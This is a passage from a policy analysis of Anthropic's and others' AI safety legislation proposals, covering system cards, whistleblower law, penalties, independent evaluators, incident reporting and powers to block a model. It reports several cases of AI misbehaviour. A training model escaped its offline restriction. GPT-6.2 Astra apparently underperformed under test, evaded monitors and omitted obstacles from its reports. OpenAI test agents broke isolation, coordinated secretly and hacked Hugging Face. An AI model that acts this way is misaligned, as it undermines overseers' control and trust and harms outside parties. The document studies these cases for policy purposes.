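| Gemini 2.5 Pro: card about three weeks after public preview | Breach, if a preview counts as deployment | Breach, if a preview counts as general access and the model was materially more capable than Google's earlier ones |
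| Deep Research: card weeks after first release | Probable breach | Depends on who had access and whether it was materially more capable |
| GPT-4.1: no card | Depends on the definition of a frontier model | Probably no breach, unless its safeguards against a listed risk were materially weaker |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved before release | No card due | No card due; in a risk report only if OpenAI deployed it internally and it was substantially riskier |
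| OpenAI's research model that got online during training, September 2026 | No card due | No card due; probably not in a risk report either |

In the last case, a separate model that was supposed to work offline got around the restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the episode on 25 September. Because the model was still in training, the company could plausibly say that it had not been deployed, even internally. The public would then have to rely on the separate duty to report incidents or on the company's voluntary disclosure.

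Business Today reported that the October 2026 draft bill would require "transparency reports for new models", but did not specify when they would be due or whether they would cover internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that developers would have to be transparent about their test findings, CNA reported. The text may still change, because Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

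### What a reader can check

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows what a detailed card offers. It covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI published it on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the same date for the models' launch, so anyone can check that the card was on time. It has a section on internal deployment and a change log, which the June framework would not require. The log is useful because cards change. By thezvi's account, OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement on launch day, first presenting a development as coming and then saying it might happen someday.

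A reader can also use the card to judge whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework. The card lists the tests behind each risk classification and the safeguards OpenAI applied. OpenAI classified both models as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It classified only Astra as High for AI self-improvement, and Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public.

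It is much harder to check whether the test results are right. In biology, OpenAI found that Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set of tests and slightly better on a more demanding set. The card also includes conflicting outside results. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Publishing the disagreement is valuable, but readers can't tell from the card whom to believe.

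thezvi suspected that the model had recognised the biology tests and performed below its real ability. This is a guess, though OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was under test. It also found the model better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings reduce the value of the other results in the card. If a model behaves differently when it knows it is under test, a complete and honest summary of the tests can still mislead.

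Outsiders cannot repeat many of the tests. One self-improvement test asks the model to find out why OpenAI's own experiments failed, using the company's code and logs. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which nobody outside the company has. Researchers with ordinary access would also struggle to verify the hacking results, because the public version refuses many of the relevant requests.

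The lack of a system card for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra leaves another gap. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release two months earlier. Without that card, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the problem or had decided to accept more of it.

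Independent scoring shows how much a card can leave out. Stanford CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, grades developers on what they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* relied heavily on the Claude 4 system card. On the first 18 questions, which concern training data, Anthropic scored on three: how it acquires data, how its web crawler works, and how it tells users that it may train on their conversations. It lost most of the others because it declined to answer, saying the information was proprietary. It also got no credit for describing how it cleans its data, partly because the card uses the word "including" before naming two methods, which leaves open how many others there are. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no point even for the first question.

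Neither of Anthropic's proposals would require this information. Omitting much of it is sensible, because the languages in a training set or the pay of data workers have little to do with catastrophic risk. The case for omitting data cleaning is weaker, since removing material about weapons is one way to limit a model's capabilities. The June 2026 framework lets developers redact trade secrets, so a company could use a legally required card to give the same answer that Anthropic gave Stanford.

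The framework sets a demanding test for the six-monthly risk reports. Someone who reads only the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the risk as someone who has seen everything. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether a report passes, because they do not know what is missing. Anthropic would have an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted text assess this.

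## False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer's own employees can also judge a published plan or system card, because they know what the company did. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal relied on them to expose false claims. In a June 2025 press release on a federal whistleblower bill, Senator Coons (2025) quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who similarly said that AI workers have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public.

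### The 2025 mechanism

Anthropic wanted each developer to publish its safety plan with a self-certification that it was complying with the plan. The law would make it illegal to lie about compliance, so an employee who exposed such a lie would be reporting a breach of law. Anthropic expected existing whistleblower protections to cover that employee, so Congress would not need to write a new whistleblower statute. Officials would not have to decide whether the plan was adequate.

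Under the legal outline, a developer would confirm before each deployment that it had put its plan into practice. It would also certify on a public website that it was complying and describe the safeguards it had applied. The outline did not specify how often the developer had to renew the certification or whether the officer responsible for the plan had to sign it.

The three-line enforcement part of Anthropic's outline bans "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance, lets "the attorney general" seek civil penalties for material violations, and gives companies a "30-day right to cure". It doesn't set an amount or maximum for the penalties. It also doesn't specify which attorney general, perhaps because Anthropic offered the framework for use at federal, state or international level. In an act of Congress, it would presumably be the US Attorney General.

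A right to cure lets a company fix a violation before it faces a penalty. The cure period usually starts when the enforcer notifies the company, though the outline leaves this open. A right to cure makes sense for a missing document or a late update, but much less for a lie, because a company that falsely certified its compliance could wait until it was caught, post a true statement and perhaps pay nothing. California's SB 53 has no cure period.

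### Reporting a lie and reporting a danger

The United States protects whistleblowers through many separate laws. A typical one forbids employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for reporting certain things to certain people, and lets the worker sue or complain to a labour agency if the employer does so. The report usually doesn't have to be correct. California, for example, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it shows a violation.

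Whether a whistleblower is protected depends partly on what they report. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, notes that traditional protections often focus on conduct that is already illegal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that California's general law works this way, while New York's also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A federal statute gives government employees similar protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, so it would cover reports of a lie about AI safety only if the lie also misled investors.

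Two invented cases show the difference. Both take place in California under Anthropic's July proposal and the state's general whistleblower law, without SB 53.

Suppose a company's plan promises that, before each new model is released, outside biologists will test whether it can help people make weapons. The company releases a model and certifies that it followed the plan. An engineer who was supposed to arrange the tests knows that they never happened and that her managers knew this. She tells the state attorney general, and the company fires her. She can sue for retaliation because she had good reason to think the company had broken the false-statement rule and she reported it to a government agency.

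In the second case, a researcher at the same company finds that the model can take over the control systems of water plants when a user asks it to. The company's plan covers only weapons and models acting against their developers' intentions, the two subjects that Anthropic's outline required, and the company has made no public claims about hacking. The researcher warns managers, who release the model anyway. He then writes to the attorney general, and the company fires him. Nobody has lied, and releasing the model broke no law, so California's general law does not protect him, though New York's law might have. The danger he reported may well be worse than the one the engineer reported.

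### What the false-statement rule misses

Suppose the company in the first case had admitted on its website that it released the model before the biologists tested it. The engineer would have had no lie to report, so the July announcement, which mentions only lying, might not have helped her. She could still have claimed protection for reporting a breach of the duty to follow the plan, which the outline and the June 2026 framework both include, even if the company never paid a fine for it.

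The water-plant case is harder to fix. Anthropic's 2026 framework would extend the plan to cyberattacks, but a company could follow a weak plan exactly and still release the model. The researcher would then have no violation to report.

The July outline mentioned only employees. AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to red-team them, deliberately trying to make them misbehave. According to LawAI, California's law does not cover contractors, though a court might consider a contractor an employee if he worked full-time for a single company for a long period.

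Anthropic's 2025 texts also did not address agreements that forbid workers from disclosing what they know. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that more than 20 public interest groups wrote to Congress on 10 June 2025 to support the Senate's whistleblower bill, citing retaliation, non-disclosure agreements and a chilling effect on insiders. Such an agreement can silence a worker even if a court would not enforce it, because the worker would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

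### The Senate bill and SB 53

Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025, about seven weeks before Anthropic published its proposal. The bill protects workers who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It also protects those who report a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure is legal.

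The bill protects current and former employees and contractors, at companies of any size, who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. A worker who wins gets their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. No contract can waive these rights.

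The water-plant researcher would have a case under this bill, but he might have to show that the company's response was inadequate as well as that the danger was real. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill but propose amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that no comparable statute imposes this double burden, and they would delete the phrase that creates it. Under the current wording, an employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill would not cover reports that a company had broken a state AI law, such as SB 53. It also would not protect the staff of outside evaluation bodies, who usually have no contract of their own with the developer. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the test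 for workers as good faith, but the bill also requires the worker's belief to be reasonable.

Anthropic's false-statement rule and the Senate bill would work well together. If Congress made false certification illegal, the engineer in the first case would be reporting a breach of federal law, and the bill would protect her in every state, even if she were a contractor. The July announcement did not mention the bill and relied on existing protections.

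In September 2025, California adopted essentially the mechanism Anthropic had proposed in July. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and the state's general law protects any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities. LawAI notes that employees had never before had this right to correct what companies said about their safety frameworks.

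SB 53 also protects some reports of lawful conduct, but only by "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could apply this to anyone who works on information security or only to members of a safety team. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In the water-plant case a user gives the order, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the researcher even if he led the safety team.

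Other parts of the law give workers more protection. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any director whom a report accuses. In court, a worker need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

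| | Senate bill, 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors | All employees for breaches of law; covered employees for some lawful dangers | Anyone who reports in good faith |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Only catastrophic risks | Internal channels for "serious public safety risks"; unclear for reports to government |
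| Agreements that forbid reporting | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Banned for covered employees | Banned |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required of large developers | Required |
| Penalty for retaliation, apart from what the worker wins | None | Up to $10,000 under the Labor Code | None listed |

Workers may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer, because companies often keep secret how much computing power they use in training. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, although Anthropic had already published a plan to comply with the law. LawAI also doubts that every protected report would lead to action, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the analysis of the Senate bill, argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*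 that the law places a far greater moral responsibility on employees than the legal responsibility it places on companies.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

The July 2025 announcement proposed making only lying illegal. The outline would also have required each plan to describe how the company protected whistleblowers from retaliation, so a company that punished one might have broken its own plan. In its December restatement, Anthropic proposed making it illegal to "punish employees who raise concerns about violations". SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, already contained a similar ban. The December wording covered only concerns about violations, so it would not have helped the water-plant researcher.

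Anthropic went much further in its June 2026 framework, asking for anonymous channels through which employees and contractors could report compliance problems or "activities that pose serious public safety risks", which seems to include lawful ones. The framework would ban retaliation against anyone who reported in good faith to the agency, federal authorities or "other appropriate recipients", as well as contracts that restricted such reports. It did not explain whether "appropriate recipients" included a state attorney general or a journalist, or whether a worker could report a lawful but dangerous activity outside the company, so Congress would have to settle both points.

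Anthropic's proposed false-statement rule covered only statements about compliance with the plan in 2025, so it might not have applied to a false test result in a system card. The 2026 version also covers required evaluations and disclosures.

The 2025 proposal would have had developers certify their compliance on a public website. The 2026 framework would have them certify to a government agency once a year, with civil penalties for "material misrepresentation", but it does not require anyone to publish the certificates. An employee who never sees a certificate cannot tell that it is false. Publishing every certificate would solve this problem at almost no cost.

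Press and law-firm accounts of the October 2026 draft bill give little detail on this subject. Business Today and Baker Botts both report that developers would have to protect whistleblowers. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft allows states to address whistleblower laws. But the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, and part of SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to reports that a developer has broken those rules. If the rules lapsed, that part might protect little, and workers would depend on being able to report breaches of the federal law that replaced them.

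### The size of the penalties

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty applies to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that makes $50 billion.

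SB 53 left in place the Labor Code's $10,000 limit on fines for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, which is a hundredth of the maximum for a false statement. LawAI thinks that a fine that size will not deter a large developer, but that a lawsuit by the worker might. Gitau and colleagues suggest a federal fine for retaliation of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

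Congress has considered higher penalties than California's. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a House discussion draft of June 2026 would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws set limits of $1 million to $3 million. A 30-day violation could then cost $30 million, which is still only 0.06% of $50 billion.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that a government agency seek penalties that scale with global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. It gave no percentages. *Policy on the AI Exponential* connects such penalties to the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, so Anthropic evidently saw them as a deterrent against releasing dangerous models as well as against lying. A fine tied to revenue would cost Anthropic more than a flat one, though how much more depends on the percentage. This is some evidence against the charge that the company writes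 rules to suit itself.

### Deliberate lies and honest mistakes

Anthropic argued in July 2025 that a ban on lying would keep enforcement "squarely focused" on companies guilty of "purposeful misconduct". This narrow focus has clear advantages while the science of testing is young. A developer can believe that it followed its plan and later find that a team misunderstood a step. If Anthropic had certified its compliance before it discovered the lapses in its 2024 evaluations, the certificate would have been false but not a lie. A law that punished every false certificate might lead companies to look less hard for their own mistakes, or to certify in vaguer terms.

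But an intent rule is hard to enforce. A prosecutor would have to show what the people behind the statement knew, and in a large company the person who signs it may not have run the tests. Managers who suspect a problem can avoid asking about it. The best evidence would probably be internal messages or testimony from someone who had warned the managers, so enforcing the rule depends heavily on protecting whistleblowers.

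Making only deliberate lies illegal could also weaken whistleblowers' protection. A worker who knows that a certificate is false, but not whether anyone lied, has less reason to believe that the company broke the law. For example, an engineer who runs tests may know which ones the company skipped but not what the legal team heard about it.

Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether a violation always requires intent. In "intentionally false or materially misleading statements", "intentionally" may apply to both kinds of statement or only to the false ones. If it applies only to the false ones, a company could break the law by issuing a misleading certificate that it honestly believed. The announcement's talk of lying suggests that both kinds require intent, but Anthropic used the same phrase again in 2026 without clarifying it.

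SB 53 avoids the problem by banning materially false or misleading statements but exempting those a company made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that made a sensible check and got the answer wrong would be safe, but one that certified without checking could be liable even if nobody could prove that it knew the truth. This seems the better rule because it protects companies that make the honest mistakes Anthropic worried about, and a worker who reports an obviously careless certificate does not have to guess at anyone's motives. However, courts would have to decide what was reasonable, which companies dislike for the same reasons they disliked the standard in SB 1047.

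The standard of proof matters more in Anthropic's 2026 version, which lists no fine for breaking the safety framework alone. If a company quietly broke it, the government would mostly have to show that the company had made a false statement. An outside evaluator might find some false statements without an insider's help, but it would be much harder to discover why a developer signed a certificate.

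## Audits, incident reports and the power to stop a release

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal had no role for an outside evaluator. A developer would test its own models, write up the results and certify that it had followed its own plan. It would not have to report incidents, and no official could keep a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for outside evaluation, incident reporting and a government power to block dangerous models. When it turned the request into a draft bill that October, many people who had wanted such powers thought the bill would make a model harder to stop.

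### What the 2025 proposal left out

In October 2024, Anthropic argued that the law should include some outside way to verify developers' published statements. By July 2025, it was relying instead on a ban on lying, which deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

If no one can block a release, a developer that is honest about its model's risks could release almost anything. A company could publish a system card admitting that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and start selling the model the same day. If its safety plan left the release decision to the chief executive, the company would have told the truth and followed its plan, so the attorney general would have little to act on.

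Anthropic defended the proposal as an interim step that would provide some protection while industry, governments and academics worked out safety standards and testing methods, which it expected to take months or years. The lack of agreed testing methods is a good reason not to let an official block models, because the official would need test results that people trust. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell from its own tests whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, and a regulator would probably have done no better.

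The immature science of testing is a weaker reason to leave out audits, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without settling what the results mean. It hardly applies to incident reports, because a company can know that someone has stolen its model weights even if that science is immature.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not require incident reports, but the company does not seem to have opposed them on principle. Two months later it endorsed SB 53, which required developers to report security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the approach Anthropic had settled on in the early years included reports of critical safety incidents. That is true of SB 53 but not of the July 2025 proposal.

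Transformer objects to the wider strategy of starting with transparency because stronger rules would then come too late. This objection matters most for the power to block a release. Laws take years to pass, so if Congress waits until the danger is obvious, that power probably won't be in place in time.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own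 agents had probably carried it out.

The 2025 proposal would not have required OpenAI to report any of this. It called for a system card at deployment, and these agents were taking part in a test. OpenAI's safety plan would have had to describe its precautions against models acting on their own, but the company would not have had to disclose that they had failed. If OpenAI had certified that it was following a plan that promised isolation, the certificate might have been misleading and an employee could have reported that, but without such a report the government would have learned of the breach from the news.

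OpenAI published a technical report in August anyway, so a legal duty might have added little in this case. But Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and made it public. If the victim had not noticed it, OpenAI might have been the only one to know, and the 2025 proposal would have let it stay silent.

### Why Anthropic asked for more

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a political reason for having stopped at transparency, besides uncertainty about what form the risks would take. Most policymakers and companies, he wrote, had seen AI as an ordinary technology, like the latest consumer app, and had little interest in anything but a hands-off approach. He said that transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on jobs were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible".

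Uncertainty about the risks would have justified a modest law even if Congress had been willing to pass a strong one. The political reason implies that Anthropic wanted a stronger law than it asked for. Both reasons may be true, but it is unclear from Amodei's account how much Anthropic would have proposed in 2025 if it had thought Congress would listen.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview and its effect on cybersecurity, and he warned that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after biological ones. Anthropic had expected compulsory disclosure to supply the evidence for stronger laws, but Amodei relied on evidence from the company's own model, and Anthropic could have publicised that evidence without any law.

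Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted rules modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to put their models through tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short. He thought AI might one day need even stricter rules if it came to resemble nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. He held off on proposing them because writing them now would be as hard as writing the current ones had been in 2024.

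### Evaluators in the June framework

The June framework would require each covered developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and "regularly" after that, though Anthropic set no interval. The evaluator would see unredacted versions of the developer's latest risk report and system cards, get access to its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to questions about safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe.

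The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering whether the report contained enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, whether the developer had good grounds for its redactions, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The evaluator could not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or architecture, but it could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

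Under this arrangement, the public would no longer have to take the developer's word for what a redacted passage contained. A developer could still ignore the review unless the law also gave an agency the power to act on it.

Anthropic admitted that a mature body of independent evaluators did not yet exist and that developers might shop around for the least demanding one. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases, that government or a common industry fund pay them, and that their staff wait for a period before moving to a developer. It would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest, and to certify their independence. Anthropic wrote that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

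The comparison with the FAA is loose because the June framework does not require anyone's approval before a release. A manufacturer needs the FAA's certificate before airlines can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft. The framework is more like the inspection and recall of cars. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on 1 January and releases a much stronger model on 1 February. It must publish a system card with the model, but the next risk report is not due until 1 July, and the evaluator's review comes after that. Customers could use the model for five months or more before an outsider published a judgement on it.

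### Which incidents count

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that would give them reason to believe it had happened. The agency would share reports with other parts of the federal government and the national laboratories, and the reports would be exempt from public records laws. Anthropic did not ask for developers or the agency to notify the public or the victims of an incident.

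The duty covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this

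The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit any of these. The agents did not steal OpenAI's weights, and nobody died or was injured. OpenAI might have had to report the breach as deception, since the agents communicated through a channel it had not approved and the test was meant to measure hacking. But its lawyers could have argued that the agents had not deceived anyone, or that catastrophic risk was no higher than before. If the duty applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it connected the attack to its agents.

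The FRONTIER Act is stricter here because its U.S. House text lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident without requiring any harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by a non-lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That seems right for an escape that reaches another company's systems, but a court might be reluctant to count a minor lapse that the developer contained within minutes.

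### The options for blocking a model

Anthropic was least sure about the blocking power, and in June it offered lawmakers a range of designs. Under every design, an agency would review the published documents for violations. It could act if a developer had not completed a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the outcome, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

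The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying more models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic then listed ways to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. It might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and a developer could challenge its decisions in a fast-tracked court review. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could allow provisional measures that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them.

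Lawmakers could combine these elements as they wished, so support for Anthropic's "power to block" could mean very different things. In a strong version, the agency could order a company to restrict a model immediately and defend the order in court afterward. In a weak version, the agency could only sue, and only after the developer or its evaluator had said in writing that the model was dangerous. If both reported a low risk and the agency's experts disagreed, the agency could act only if it could fault the evaluator's qualifications or the time or access the evaluator had. The choice of evaluator would then largely determine whether the government could act.

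### The October 2026 draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill answered many of these questions. According to CNA's summary of a Politico report, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that saw a danger in the first week of a ten-week assessment would therefore apparently have no duty to report it until the assessment ended nine weeks later.

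To stop the model, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model.

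The court could issue an order only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

| | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Qualified evaluators; licensing suggested | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Evaluators with a licence from Commerce |
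| Who pays evaluators | Government or pooled funding suggested | The developer may pay | Commerce writes rules on funding and conflicts of interest |
| Model escapes a test and enters outside systems, with no injury | Reportable only if it also involved weight theft, catastrophe or serious deception | Reportable, according to Anthropic | Probably reportable as loss of control |
| Risk needed to block a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent risk above the death, injury or damage thresholds | Emergency power that Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers stronger than the draft's |
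| Updating the rules | Agency keeps guidance current | Almost entirely up to Congress | Commerce reviews its rules on safety frameworks at least yearly |

Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for. A company can plan for a remote danger with little effort. The draft uses the figures to decide when a court may stop a model, and adds that the risk must be imminent.

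The word "imminent" could matter more than the figures. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a trained biologist through the year of work needed to make a dangerous virus. Under the June framework, an evaluator could call this a significant risk and the agency could act. Under the October draft, the developer could argue that the risk was not imminent, because nobody was known to be trying and any attack was at least a year away. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The risk from the virus model would arguably be present as soon as the public could use it.

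Others objected to how much harm the bill would tolerate. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. Leaving out fraud is easier to defend, since the bill concerns catastrophic risk and other laws punish fraud. But if the draft follows California in counting damage from a single incident, many smaller harms could add up to large losses that it doesn't cover. A model that helped 200 criminals do $20 million of damage each would cause $4 billion in losses without coming near the threshold.

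### What the critics attacked and what they credited

Bullock was the mildest of the prominent critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers by proposing a bill at all. He also thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in places, because evaluators would work with a developer continuously and have better access to information. But he considered the access clause "a little undercooked" and thought it might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

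He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in two places, the government's power to write rules and its emergency power to shut down a model. He later also criticised the draft for not requiring evaluators to have a government licence. He warned, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because a developer could pay an evaluator for a harsh report and then hire someone else the next time.

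Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to approve an evaluator's methods before licensing it, and would have to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The evaluator could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. An evaluator would therefore risk its licence by being lenient. Under the draft, evaluators could lose customers by being strict, and the critics found no comparable risk from being lenient.

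Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw "some good and sensible parts" but thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected most to two clauses that together would stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe and make a federal suspension very hard to obtain. Commerce would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the harm, and the judge would be required to weigh the costs of acting but not the costs of failing to act.

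A defender could fairly answer the charge of imbalance by saying that the judge would already have found an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses, so the danger of doing nothing would be plain. But this does not explain why a judge who had found that more than 50 people might soon die should then have to consider the developer's losses.

Hashim, who writes for Transformer, praised the draft's provisions on company security and its coverage of containment failures and automated AI research. But he thought its rigidity was indefensible for a company that expected such rapid progress. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Anthropic had argued the opposite a year earlier, writing in its endorsement of SB 53 that regulators "should have the ability to update rules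 as needed".

### Anthropic's motive and its reply

Several critics thought Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. The company had reason to worry because the Trump administration had, according to AFP, barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

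Bullock read the same facts more sympathetically. He argued that a person who took safety seriously might still weaken the emergency and rulemaking powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, because a president hostile to one AI company could abuse those two provisions most easily.

The fear of abuse is reasonable, and the draft's court process would address it. But Anthropic's own June framework had suggested a different process, in which the government acts immediately and the order lapses unless a court upholds it. Mowshowitz argued for something similar on thezvi. He said a dangerous model might do irreversible harm while a court deliberated, so the government should take it down first and give the developer a quick way to challenge the order. He pointed out that Washington had already suspended a model this way without a formal procedure, and thought the episode had damaged trust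 in American technology.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. He said the draft was for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. He compared the process for blocking a release with how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He agreed that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, but he did not say which part of the test Anthropic would relax. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, and that in such cases a court can issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice.

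Cimino defended the thresholds as California's and said they did not limit a company's liability, but accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz thought the Hugging Face breach had already shown that they were too high, since it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had reached them. A court might still have been able to act, because the draft's test is the harm a model might do, and a breach without casualties can be evidence of a much larger danger.

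Anthropic's proposal would at least have required a report of the breach. Cimino said that, in response to the summer's incidents, Anthropic had added a duty to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and had proposed letting courts halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement. It would let a court stop a developer from using a model it had never released.

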